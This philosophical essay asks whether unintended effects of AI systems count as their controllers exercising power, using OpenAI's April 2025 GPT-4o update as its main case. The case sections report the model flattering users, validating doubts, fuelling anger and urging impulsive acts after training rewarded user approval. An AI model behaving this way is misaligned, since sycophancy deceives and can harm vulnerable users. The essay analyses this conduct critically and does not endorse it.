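# Whether the unintended effects of a deployed AI system are an exercise of power by its controllers

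## What is being asked: effects, intentions and power

Companies that build and run AI systems affect the people who use them, sometimes in ways that nobody at the company intended. A chatbot may encourage a user's delusion. A recommendation system may make a small business hard to find. Whether such effects are an exercise of power by the company is a question for social and political philosophy, where writers have disputed the meaning of "power" for decades. The sociologist Max Weber tied power to carrying out one's own will, so on his view an effect that nobody willed looks more like a failure of power than a use of it. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, counts some unintended effects as power, provided the powerful could have foreseen them. The philosopher Peter Morriss distinguishes having a power from exercising it, so a company could have power over its users without having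 used it in a given case.

The controllers of an AI system are the organisations that train it or put it into service, and that can change or withdraw it. Often a single company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Where two organisations share the work, the developer trains the system and the deployer puts it into service.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many soon noticed that its answers had become absurdly flattering. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and praise them whether or not they deserve it. More seriously, OpenAI said the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced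 their negative emotions.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said briefly that it had meant the update to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective, and that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail.

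To update a model, OpenAI's engineers take one that has already had its basic training, train it further on sample answers written by people or other models, and then run reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model produces answers to a prompt, the engineers score them with a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A reward signal may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight on each one shape the model's behaviour.

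For the April update, the engineers added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tried it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs signal had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

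OpenAI went ahead with the release after generally good results from its automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and from an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. None of the tests that OpenAI ran before release tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company was researching neighbouring problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

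OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the numbers were good, and a week later described that as the wrong call.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less innocent account of the same days in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, a measure the product team cared about. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss the sycophancy problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. The two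 accounts are hard to reconcile, but both could be true, since a team can discuss a fault at length without recording it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, people inside the company had identified the sycophancy before the new version reached the public.

Users complained at once, and OpenAI reversed the update quickly. One user had jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and received a reply that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the effect by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

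The rollback was also incomplete. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored an update from late March, which was one of the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called too sycophantic. The company did not go further back because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It is hard to say how much harm the April version did. The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but they do not tie those cases specifically to the April version, which was live for only a few days.

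### Intended, foreseen, wanted

OpenAI wrote that the model had affected people "in ways that were not intended". Suppose that is true. It still leaves open whether anyone at the company expected the effect, and ordinary usage makes the gap easy to miss. When the American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote his classic article on the subject in 1936, his title spoke of the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action. Later social scientists mostly preferred "unintended consequences" and used the two phrases as if they meant the same. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones*, reprint a small table by Frank de Zwart, a critic of that habit, which keeps them apart. With a description in each cell in place of his letters, it looks like this:

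| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | What the agent acted to bring about | A side effect that the agent saw coming |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | A side effect that took the agent by surprise |

The standard example for the upper right cell comes from medicine. A doctor prescribes a drug to relieve pain, knowing that it may cause nausea and having weighed that against the relief. She does not want her patient to feel sick, and the sickness does not help relieve the pain, so it is neither her aim nor her means. If she later calls the nausea "unintended", she is telling the truth, but her patient still does not know whether she foresaw it. A reaction that no doctor had any reason to expect would go in the cell below.

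De Zwart leaves the lower left cell empty on the ground that nobody can intend what they do not anticipate. This is right only if "anticipate" means having an effect in view, since one must at least have thought of an effect to act for its sake. People can intend an effect without expecting it to happen. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, for example, intends to win but knows that she probably won't.

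Singh and Kotasthane would fill this cell differently. When an agent aims at a benefit and gets more of it than planned, they count the surplus as intended but unanticipated. A company might want to raise daily use of its product by 5 percent and see it rise by 20. If it wanted as much growth as it could get, it intended the whole rise and only the amount was a surprise. If it wanted only 5 percent, because its servers could not handle more, the extra growth was unintended and belongs on the right of the table. So the surplus does not obviously need a cell of its own. Their point about quantity is still a good one, because people often foresee what kind of effect an action will have but badly misjudge its size.

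They also object that the table invites readers to assume that unintended effects are bad. Their counterexample is a government that withdraws banknotes to catch tax evaders and finds that people have also taken up digital payments. The government did not intend this, but may welcome it. Whether an agent wanted an effect is therefore a third question, separate from whether the agent intended it or foresaw it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, likewise allows that an agent may favour a by-product that it never set out to produce. An agent's attitude to an effect can also change over time, as it learns what it has done.

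The record on intention is fairly clear for the April update. OpenAI wanted to improve the model's personality, and neither its own accounts nor the newspaper investigation suggests that anyone chose flattery as the way to do it. But staff did choose to reward answers that users liked, and flattery is one reason people like an answer. Flattery was thus a means to high scores during training, though no person had selected it as one.

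Whether OpenAI foresaw the effect is much harder to settle, partly because the answer depends on how the effect is described. OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", that some testers sensed a problem, and that the company expected the update to be fairly subtle. At least part of the company seems to have foreseen that this version would be somewhat too eager to please, but there is no sign that anyone foresaw that it would fuel people's anger and urge them into impulsive acts. Singh and Kotasthane's remark about quantity applies here. It is also unclear whose expectation should count as OpenAI's if the team that looks after the model's tone expects an effect and the managers who approve the release do not, and de Zwart's table does not resolve this.

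OpenAI had written against flattery in its Model Spec, and it withdrew a new release within days to get rid of it, which is strong evidence that it did not want the flattery. It did welcome the higher ratings that came with the flattery, at least until the weekend. If Altman described the restored March version accurately, then from that Monday on OpenAI was knowingly serving a model that still flattered people somewhat, for the sake of its mathematics and coding. Like the nausea in the doctor example, this remaining flattery was foreseen but not intended, so the same behaviour had moved from the lower right of the table, or somewhere near it, to the upper right.

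### Power to, power over, and the use of either

None of this yet shows that anybody exercised power. That depends on what power is, and theorists disagree. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes one conception on which all social power is ultimately power over other people, and a rival on which the core notion is the power to effect outcomes.

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about. OpenAI has the power to retrain, release and withdraw GPT-4o, and it would have these powers even if the effects on other people were trivial.

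Power over someone is the ability to shape what they do, think or undergo. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives a minimal version in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might directly make his life better or worse, change his options, or change his beliefs and desires. A flattering chatbot works mostly in the last way, by leaving people surer of their ideas, or angrier, than they would have been. Lazar adds that an agent who can affect each of a great many people very slightly has little power over any one of them but may have a great deal over all of them together. This matters when a system has 500 million users. Lazar holds that such power belongs to those who design or deploy the system as long as they have effective control of it, meaning that they can in practice determine or correct how it behaves.

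Having a power is different from exercising it. A landlord who may evict a tenant has that power all year but exercises it only when he serves notice. Some of the best-known definitions of power blur this distinction by defining power through its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes how Lukes, who once defined power this way, came to regard it as "a potentiality, not an actuality", something a person can hold and never use.

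On 23 April 2025, before anything had gone wrong, OpenAI could already change overnight how ChatGPT talked to everyone who used it. It exercised that ability when it released the update and again when it withdrew it. Hardly anyone would dispute either statement. People disagree about whether the flattery, an unintended effect of the release, was something OpenAI did to users with its power or merely something that happened to them as a result.

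### What depends on the answer

This dispute is about more than a word, because people use the concept of power to answer practical and moral questions. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) recount Morriss's explanation of why people need the concept. People want to know whom to hold responsible for what happens to them. They also want to know who can get things done. The CIA, in an example Hayward and Lukes borrow from the political theorist Brian Barry, needs to know whom to bribe. And when people judge a society, they want to know how far its members are free from the power of others.

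Responsibility is the most pressing of these in OpenAI's case. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states filed suits in October, accusing the company of a variety of illegal activities. These officials do not need a theory of power to win, just as the maker of a faulty kettle may owe its customers compensation without having ruled over them. The theory affects whether the complaint is that OpenAI was careless with a product or that it misused a position from which it could shape how millions of people think. In his dialogue with Hayward, Lukes holds that we locate power partly to fix responsibility for outcomes. He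 includes political responsibility, which concerns what the powerful should do next as well as what they deserve for what they have done.

The practical question of whom to petition is easier, because a person can answer it without knowing whether anyone exercised power. Users who disliked the flattery in the new version of ChatGPT complained to and about OpenAI, and within days OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI was the right company to petition because it had the power to change the model, and that would have been true even if the flattery had been an accident no one could have predicted.

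If the flattery was an exercise of power, then for a few days OpenAI was acting on the beliefs and moods of a very large number of people who had not agreed to it. If it was not, those people were unlucky to be using faulty software. Even in that case, they may have been subject to OpenAI's power, because the company could change how a chatbot that many of them consulted about their private lives behaved towards them. By its own account, OpenAI did not proactively announce the April change because it had expected it to be subtle.

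## Power as carrying out one's will: Weber and the intention requirement

People who deny that an unintended effect can be an exercise of power usually rely, directly or indirectly, on one sentence from Weber's *Economy and Society*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1920. Almost every study of power refers to him, according to Anter in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*. The German text, *Grundriss der Sozialökonomik, III. Abteilung, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (Weber, 1921), defines *Macht*, or power, as "jede Chance, innerhalb einer sozialen Beziehung den eignen Willen auch gegen Widerstreben durchzusetzen". In English, power is any chance a person has of carrying out his own will within a social relationship, even if others resist. Weber added that it makes no difference what the chance rests on ("gleichviel worauf diese Chance beruht").

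### What the definition requires

The German word *Chance* can mean an opportunity or a probability. Anter thinks "probability" is the best paraphrase, and the older English translation, Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society* (1922), uses it too. Power therefore comes in degrees. A mayor who can expect to win nine disputes in ten has more power than one who can expect to win two.

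Weber used "social relationship" to mean, roughly, people who take account of one another in what they do. OpenAI and a ChatGPT user plausibly have such a relationship, since the company designs the product with its users in mind and they use it with some idea of who made it. If ChatGPT encourages a user to stop speaking to her brother, who has never used it, it is less clear that the company has a social relationship with him.

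The older translation of Weber's definition is slightly misleading about resistance. It says that the powerful person carries out his will "despite resistance", which suggests that somebody must be resisting. The German "auch gegen" means "even against", so a person whom nobody opposes can still have power if he would probably prevail against opposition. This matters for AI because users seldom resist an influence they have not noticed. Anter points out that resistance does not end a power relationship. The weaker party may hate the ruler and even rebel, but the relationship lasts as long as the ruler still has a chance of prevailing.

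Weber thought any quality of a person and any set of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will, so he called the concept of power "sociologically amorphous" and soon dropped it for a narrower one. For an AI company, that position might rest on the popularity of its app, the habits of its users, or its ability to change the software overnight. Weber's definition allows all of these, so if it excludes the flattery of April 2025, it must be because of the words "one's own will".

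Weber defined power in terms of will (*Willen*) rather than intention (*Absicht*). Anter describes this element as both voluntaristic and intentional, and most later writers have taken it to mean intention. Will and intention differ slightly, since a person can favour something without intending it. But an effect that the agent neither intended nor favoured falls outside his will on either reading.

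### From having power to exercising it

Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will. Someone can have that chance without using it, as a landlord can have the power to evict without evicting anyone. His definition therefore explains what it is to have power but does not settle what it is to exercise it.

Anter, by contrast, argues that power for Weber is nothing that one could "have" or "possess", because it arises from action and stays bound to it. That is hard to reconcile with Weber's word *Chance*, which Anter himself treats as Weber's most original contribution. Anter may mean only that nobody can store up power apart from other people, which seems right. He also observes that Weber never explained how a person asserts his will, so a Weberian account of the exercise of power has to supply that explanation.

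On the obvious account, a person exercises power when she uses her chance to carry out her will. She wants something that involves other people, acts to get it, and gets it because she acted. By this account, an effect that nobody willed is not an exercise of power, however large it is. This conclusion is Weberian, although Weber himself did not state it.

The verdict is narrower than it sounds, because a company that fails once can still have a great deal of power. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of getting each new model to behave as it wants. About one release in twenty will still go wrong, and one such failure is little evidence that the company's chance was lower than 95 percent.

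Weber defines power as a chance, and a chance is always a chance of some particular outcome, so how much power OpenAI had depends on which outcome we specify. OpenAI was nearly certain to succeed in releasing a new version of GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people, but its chance of having that version behave as it hoped was evidently lower.

### Power without commands

Weber preferred the narrower concept of *Herrschaft*, variously translated as domination, rulership, authority and "imperative control". It is the chance that specifiable people will obey a command with a specific content. A Bedouin chief who levies payments from caravans passing his stronghold has *Herrschaft* over whoever is in them. Being able to dictate prices does not by itself give a monopolist *Herrschaft*. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has it only if its managers can also give those banks orders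 and expect them to comply because they are orders. Weber admitted that the boundary is blurred, and that every intermediate step exists between owing money and debt slavery.

An AI company does not have *Herrschaft* over its users in this sense. OpenAI can command its own engineers, but ChatGPT's users have no duty to obey it and can close the app.

Elsewhere in *Economy and Society*, Weber used the word more broadly. In her lecture slides on power, the sociologist Anna Schwarz lists two opposite types that he described there: domination by authority, and domination through a constellation of interests, above all through a monopoly. In the second type, the dominant party issues no commands. The others remain formally free, but the dominant party controls something they need, so they accept its terms out of self-interest. This type better describes a popular AI product, which people use because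 it is useful to them, on whatever terms the company sets.

Weber's domination through interests doesn't require commands, so the absence of orders is a poor reason for denying that an AI company exercises power over its users. But it still requires that the powerful party carry out its will. A monopolist, for example, sets a price because he wants that price, and his customers pay it.

### Russell, Wrong and Goldman

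Three later writers kept the connection between power and what the agent is after, and each drew it a little differently.

In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". The effects need not be on people, so a farmer who dams a stream to water his field is exercising power. Russell wrote of producing effects, whereas Weber wrote of a chance of doing so. Taken literally, Russell's definition means that power exists only when it is used, although he often wrote of it as an ability. OpenAI did not intend the flattery, so producing it was not power under Russell's definition.

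The sociologist Dennis Wrong revised Russell's definition. He counted a person as powerful if she is able to bring about "intended and foreseen effects" in other people's lives, whether or not she uses that ability. The restriction to other people excludes the farmer, and the word "foreseen" excludes flukes. Suppose a junior official writes a memo in the faint hope of stopping a war, expecting no one to read it, and the war stops because of it. She has produced an intended effect, which is power under Russell's definition but not under Wrong's, because she never expected the memo to work. Weber would presumably have said that she had very little power, because her chance of success was tiny.

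The philosopher Alvin Goldman started his 1972 account of power from the idea of getting what one wants. Roughly, a person has power over whether something happens if it would happen if she wanted it and would not happen if she wanted the opposite. The second condition excludes people who are merely lucky. Someone who hopes for sunshine and gets it has no power over the weather, because the sun would have shone even if she had wanted rain. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defends a similar idea, that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

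Goldman's test gives an odd result for the April update. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to flatter people, but ChatGPT flattered them anyway, so on a simple reading the company had no power over whether it did. By the following Tuesday, the company could remove most of the flattery, and did. Its staff and equipment had not changed in those four days, but it had learned what was happening. On this way of thinking, much of an agent's power depends on what the agent has noticed.

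Parietti (2015) argues in *On the Concept of Power* that nearly all definitions of this kind are circular, because they explain power by what an agent "can" do, and "can" just means "has the power to". He may be right, but the dispute here is about what should follow "can", and a circular definition may still get that right.

### The argument for requiring intention

The argument starts from a point almost everyone accepts, that causing something is not enough for power. Gilabert distinguishes mere causal powers, such as water's capacity to dissolve sugar or a man's capacity to displace water when he falls into a pond, from the powers people have as agents. *Reframing Power* draws a similar line between force, meaning causal productivity, and power, which involves agency. The point also holds when the effects fall on people. A train passenger who gives a dozen others flu has harmed them,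 but he has not exercised power over them.

Exercising power must therefore involve more than causing an effect, and defenders of the requirement say that the effect must also be linked to the agent's will. The political philosopher Rainer Forst, whose theory Gilabert discusses, says that when one person exercises power over another, the change in what the other thinks or does must match the first person's intentions and be "not just a side effect". A good reason to think this is that a threat and a sneeze may both clear a room, but only the person making the threat is using other people's reactions for a purpose.

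This is also the weakest point in the argument, because the example shows that something needed for power is missing but not that the missing element is intention. The passenger with flu did not intend to infect anybody, but he also may not have known he was ill, had no control over who caught it, and held no position that exposed the others to him in particular. Any of these might explain why his case is not one of power.

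Abizadeh goes further and defends a kind of power that works through the responses a person elicits from others, rather than through the person's intentional actions. A rich uncle whose relatives compete to please him may never ask them for anything. If he has power over them, it can work without his doing anything on purpose. But it may still depend on his will, because the relatives are trying to guess what he would like.

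The argument concludes that an effect against the agent's will shows a failure of power. Wrong similarly held that when people try to exercise power and do not produce the effects they intended, their power is absent or has failed. This seems right when the agent was trying to achieve something else. But agents have no view about many unintended effects. If millions of people start writing emails in the style of their chatbot, the company behind it may have neither wanted nor opposed the change. In that case, the company's power has not failed, and under the intention requirement the new style is not something the company did with its power.

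### The commander whose soldiers refuse

The best-known definition of power in political science omits the agent's will. In 1957 Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Parietti calls this a simplified version of Weber's definition.

The political theorist Terence Ball gives an example that shows a problem with this simplification. A commander gives his soldiers an order, and they loudly refuse. He has caused them to do something they would not otherwise have done, since they would have had no reason to shout without the order. Taken literally, Dahl's formula counts the shouting as a sign of the commander's power over them, when it is much better evidence that he is losing that power. The philosopher John Searle's later version avoids this problem because it requires that A can "intentionally get S to do what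 A wants". Parietti prefers it to Dahl's partly because it avoids problems Ball had raised.

Ball's example is strong evidence against the view that any reaction is enough for power, but weaker evidence that the reaction must be intended. The soldiers did the opposite of what the commander wanted, so a theorist who cared about control and not intention would reach the same verdict.

A small change to the story separates the two. Suppose the commander orders his soldiers to hold the east bridge, but the radio garbles the message and they hear "west". They set off at once and spend a cold night on the wrong bridge. He did not intend this, but it would be strange to say that his power over them had failed, since they went only because they believed he had told them to. A Weberian can reasonably reply that he exercised power in getting them to march and that their going west was an accident.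 Still, the soldiers will complain about the night on the west bridge, and they were there in large part because of his authority over them.

The flattery is more like the case of the wrong bridge than the case of the refusal. ChatGPT's users used the model OpenAI gave them and did not defy the company. The model's behaviour departed from what OpenAI wanted, so the episode is evidence of imperfect control over the model and hardly any evidence of weakness towards the users.

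### The release and the behaviour

A Weberian would divide the April update in the same way. OpenAI decided to give the new version to people using ChatGPT's default model, and they got it whether or not they would have chosen it. On this view, the company exercised power by releasing the new version, because it carried out its will. But it had not decided that the new version should flatter users, and its own written rules discouraged flattery, so the flattery was not part of that exercise of power.

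Philosophers of action often distinguish between descriptions of a single action, so the release and the flattery can be distinguished even if users did not experience them separately. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. He did one thing, which was intentional as turning on the light and unintentional as alerting the prowler. The intention requirement in effect treats the exercise of power as depending on the description in the same way. Its critics should challenge this, because not everything about an action depends on how it is described. If the light also wakes a baby, the man woke the baby whether or not he meant to.

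### Less control, less power

The intention requirement implies that the less a company controls its product, the less power it exercises through the product's behaviour, however much that behaviour changes people's lives. Many people will find this hard to accept. Suppose two companies have equally popular chatbots. One has excellent control over its model and uses it to make people very slightly fonder of the company's own shopping service. The other has barely tested its model, and within a few months the chatbot has talked thousands of people into leaving their jobs and marriages, which nobody at the company wanted or expected. Under the intention requirement, only the first company exercised power over its users through what its chatbot told them. A company could even reduce the power it exercises by deliberately not finding out what its model was likely to do.

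A defender can accept most of this. Power and impact often occur without each other. A lorry whose brakes have failed may do more damage than its driver could ever have brought himself to do on purpose, but nobody thinks the brake failure made him more powerful. The careless company also keeps whatever chance it had of getting its way with its users; it just can't claim to have got its way when the marriages broke up.

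The lorry is an imperfect comparison because the driver did not choose to have faulty brakes. A king who throws dice to decide which village will pay a new tax does not care which one it is, and does not know until the dice land. He still exercises power over the village that pays, because he meant to tax whichever one came up. A company that releases a model with little idea how it will behave, and intends people to have it regardless, is somewhere between the driver and the king. It is closer to the king if it would have released the model however it turned out to behave. OpenAI withdrew its version within days of finding out how it behaved, which puts it closer to the driver.

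The defender's main reply is that we can criticize the careless company without using the word "power". The company owed its users care, failed to take it, and they suffered as a result. That is negligence, and it is just as serious if the company never imposed its will on anyone. Talk of power might even weaken the complaint, since the company could truthfully answer that it had never tried to control anybody's marriage.

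The defender would not be giving up an explanation either. Guzzini (2007), in *Re-reading Weber*, reports Morriss's view that statements about power "summarise observations; they do not explain them". The reward signals and the gaps in the tests explain why GPT-4o flattered people, and adding that OpenAI was powerful would not improve that explanation.

This is convincing as an answer about blame. It is less convincing for someone who wants to judge how a society distributes power, which Morriss treats as a separate reason for having the concept. A list of negligent acts would not serve her purpose, because it would include the garage that botched the lorry's brakes and leave out a very careful company that shapes what half the country reads. Here the defender has to appeal instead to the power that companies have, whether or not a given effect was a use of it.

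Negligence also requires harm, and many unintended effects cause none. If a chatbot changes how millions of people write their emails, nobody is worse off in a way that a court would recognise, and the company has not been careless. By the defender's account, it has not exercised power either. Wrong called such cases influence, and he thought that unintended influence was far more common than power. A defender can likewise say that an AI company may influence many more people than it exercises power over. That may not reassure someone who dislikes one company changing how everybody writes.

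## Unintended effects that the controllers welcome or accept

On one view, an agent can exercise power in producing an effect she did not intend, provided she favoured it or was at least willing to have it. This is a middle position between requiring intention and counting everything an agent causes. White (1971) argued for a version of it in *Power and Intention*. White thought that much of the debate about intention had gone wrong because it made people out to be more deliberate than they are. People often act from habit or by rule of thumb, and it would be odd if a minister stopped exercising power whenever she did so. White concluded that a person who exercises power must normally have a favourable attitude to the effects.

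White chose the word "favourable" because it is general enough to cover anything from a strong desire to mild approval. It therefore fits a company that never planned for people to confide in its chatbot but rather likes that they do. White accepted that such a general criterion makes a precise analysis of power impossible. *The Problem of Power* (1972) similarly denies that an exercise of power can have a simple and complete definition. This may be true, but it is not much help with an effect that a company half likes, regrets but tolerates, or comes to like only later. Abizadeh, writing in December 2025, tries to be more exact.

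### Abizadeh's three tests

Abizadeh starts from the idea that an agent's power is her capacity to obtain what she might want. In one of his examples, a man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief sees the wallet and robs him. The man helps to cause the robbery, but he does not exercise power over the thief. An undercover police officer who shows his wallet to make a known mugger strike does exercise power, because he favours the outcome, even though his gesture and the mugger's response are the same as in the first case.

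Abizadeh calls this the welcome test, and it has two forms. We judge whether someone has used power successfully by whether she favoured the outcome that occurred. We judge whether she has power at all by whether the outcome would occur if she favoured it. The second form allows for people who do not want the power they have. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

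Exercising power has two further requirements. The outcome must result from the agent's intentional actions (the intentional action test), and her favouring the outcome must help to explain the intention with which she acted (the linkage test). Suppose a woman's headlights frighten off a burglar as she drives to work. She passes the first two tests, because she is glad about it and was driving on purpose, but she fails the linkage test, because her dislike of burglars had nothing to do with why she was driving.

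An agent who intends the outcome automatically passes the linkage test. Abizadeh thinks an agent can also pass it without intending the outcome, and most of his examples show how this can happen.

Abizadeh holds that one way an agent can exercise power in bringing about an effect she does not intend is by favouring it, when that attitude either explains her intention directly or is an instance of a more general attitude that explains it. Abizadeh's main case is a film mogul who coerces women into sex by using his power over their careers. The mogul also causes two effects he does not intend. Women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgement on set, and years later he goes to prison. When he acts, he favours the deference but not going to prison. Abizadeh holds that the mogul exercises power in bringing about the deference, because his liking for it and his intention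 to coerce women have a common source, such as a general preference for subordinating them.

The example is convincing about prison but less so about the deference. Suppose a second mogul commits the same crimes but finds yes-men tiresome and wants his actors to argue with him. They still defer to him for the same reason, that he can end their careers. It would be strange if the deference were a product of the first mogul's power but only a side effect of the second's. Abizadeh discusses a milder case, in which a lieutenant's subordinates adopt his outlook and he regrets it because he would have liked a wider range of advice. Abizadeh says the lieutenant may still be exercising power, but explaining how requires another way of passing the linkage test.

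### Taking the results as they come

Abizadeh develops this other way with a case adapted from White. A prime minister cannot reliably predict the results of any of her options because her circumstances are so uncertain. She acts out of habit, or because she thinks procedure requires it, and she is indifferent between the possible results. If only intended effects counted, she would have no power to bring about anything beyond the act itself, which Abizadeh reasonably calls absurd for a prime minister.

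His solution is that she favours acting as she does and favours her own action bringing about the result, whatever it is. He calls the second attitude favouring her own power efficacy. In general, an agent passes the linkage test for an outcome, even one she dislikes, if she favours an overall set of outcomes that includes it, favours her own efficacy in producing that set, and acts as she does because of these attitudes.

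The same reasoning covers a devout tyrant whose only aim is to carry out the directives of his religious adviser. His subjects' well-being depends entirely on what he does, but he gives them no thought, so he neither intends nor favours any particular effect on them. He still obviously exercises enormous power over them, which makes him probably the best single counterexample to the intention requirement. Abizadeh also mentions industrial "disrupters", who change things just to see what happens.

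A company that released an experimental chatbot, welcoming or accepting whatever it did to people, would be exercising power through those effects, even if it knew little about them in advance. Counting such effects as exercises of power avoids one of the stranger results of requiring intention, which is that a company could reduce the power it exercises by deliberately not finding out what its model was likely to do.

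Even disrupters, though, would presumably not welcome their own bankruptcy, and nobody favours every effect that an action might have. When an agent did not foresee an effect, the natural question is whether she would still have gone ahead if she had known about it.

### Three effects of ChatGPT's updates

OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 had several kinds of effects. Three of them have the following results on Abizadeh's tests, if the most likely reading of the evidence is correct.

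| Effect | Welcome? | By intentional action? | Linked to the company's intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people using ChatGPT more often | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a wish for more use helped to explain the updates |
| Flattery that remained in the restored March version | Only as part of a package | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI also favoured its own efficacy |
| Flattery in the April version, which OpenAI withdrew | No | Yes | Mostly not |

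Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a series of updates in early 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT. Suppose that nobody planned the increase. OpenAI was still pleased with it. Its product team cared about how often people came back, and a spokesperson told the reporters that return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". If staff made the chatbot warmer partly because they generally wanted a product that people return to, the growth is linked to their intention, as the deference was to the mogul's. If they made the changes only to improve its science and coding, and the growth pleased managers afterwards, the growth fails the linkage test, because an attitude formed later cannot explain what someone intended earlier.

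More use may also have been an aim of the updates from the start, in which case it was not an unintended effect. It was certainly an aim by October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. But the memo is weak evidence of what the company wanted in March. The user retention records that state attorneys general have demanded, according to Tech Times, may be better evidence.

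OpenAI seems to have regretted the flattery in the March version, which it restored to keep gains in areas such as mathematics. Altman counted that version among the updates that were too sycophantic, whereas OpenAI told the public that it gave "more balanced responses". Both statements can be true, because the March version was more balanced than the one it replaced. If Altman was speaking for the company, it disliked the remaining flattery but accepted it to keep those gains. Judging by how companies generally behave, OpenAI probably also favoured its own efficacy and wanted people to get help with mathematics from its product rather than a competitor's, but this is a guess about its motives.

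The April version is harder to classify. The linkage test concerns the attitude that OpenAI acted on when it released the model. At that point the company favoured the release, which it expected to be a fairly subtle change, though it favoured neither the release as a whole nor the flattery once it knew how the model behaved. Some staff apparently expected flattery too, if employees are right about the Slack channel where they discussed it. The company would then have accepted some flattery as a side effect of the update and got much more than that. On Abizadeh's account, only the flattery it had accepted would be an exercise of power. This result is untidy but not absurd, since a landlord who accepts that building work will disturb his tenants for a week has not accepted that it will flood their kitchens.

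It follows that the milder flattery of the March version is a better candidate for an exercise of power than the extreme flattery of the April version. OpenAI knew about the March flattery and left it in the default chatbot of hundreds of millions of people, whereas it removed the April flattery within days of finding out about it. The conclusion sounds wrong if power is a matter of how much an agent affects people, but more plausible given how OpenAI responded in each case.

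### How much the package lets in

Anyone who acts despite a known bad side effect prefers acting, with that side effect, to not acting. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes nausea would rather her patient have both relief and nausea than neither. A commuter who knows that her car adds to the traffic jam would rather get to work and lengthen the jam than stay at home. If this preference were enough to make a side effect an exercise of power, the doctor would be exercising power over her patient by making him feel sick, and the commuter over everyone stuck behind her. Almost every regretted effect of an AI system would also count, because companies seldom keep a product running unless they think it is worth having on the whole.

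Abizadeh's efficacy condition keeps some of these cases from counting as exercises of power. The commuter wants to be at work, but she does not want to be the one who brings about a set of outcomes that includes the jam. She would be just as happy if a colleague had dropped her at the office. Similarly, a clinic might put a chatbot on its booking line to clear a backlog and regret that some elderly patients stop ringing. If the clinic would have been equally satisfied had the backlog cleared by itself, it does not favour its own efficacy, and losing those patients is not an exercise of its power. The disrupters are different, because they want to be the ones who shake up an industry.

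How much the condition excludes depends on how strictly one reads it. On a loose reading, an agent favours her own efficacy if she wants her action to work. Nearly everyone who acts on purpose wants that, including the commuter and the clinic, so the condition would exclude only a few reluctant people, such as a bailiff who carries out an eviction while hoping that it fails.

On a strict reading, she must care that the results come about through her. This excludes the commuter. But suppose two councillors vote for a bypass, and both regret the noise it will bring to a nearby village. One enjoys making such decisions. The other would much rather have left it to somebody else and votes only because it is her job. The strict reading awkwardly implies that only the first exercises power over the villagers in exposing them to the noise, although both cast the same vote with the same knowledge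 and the same effect.

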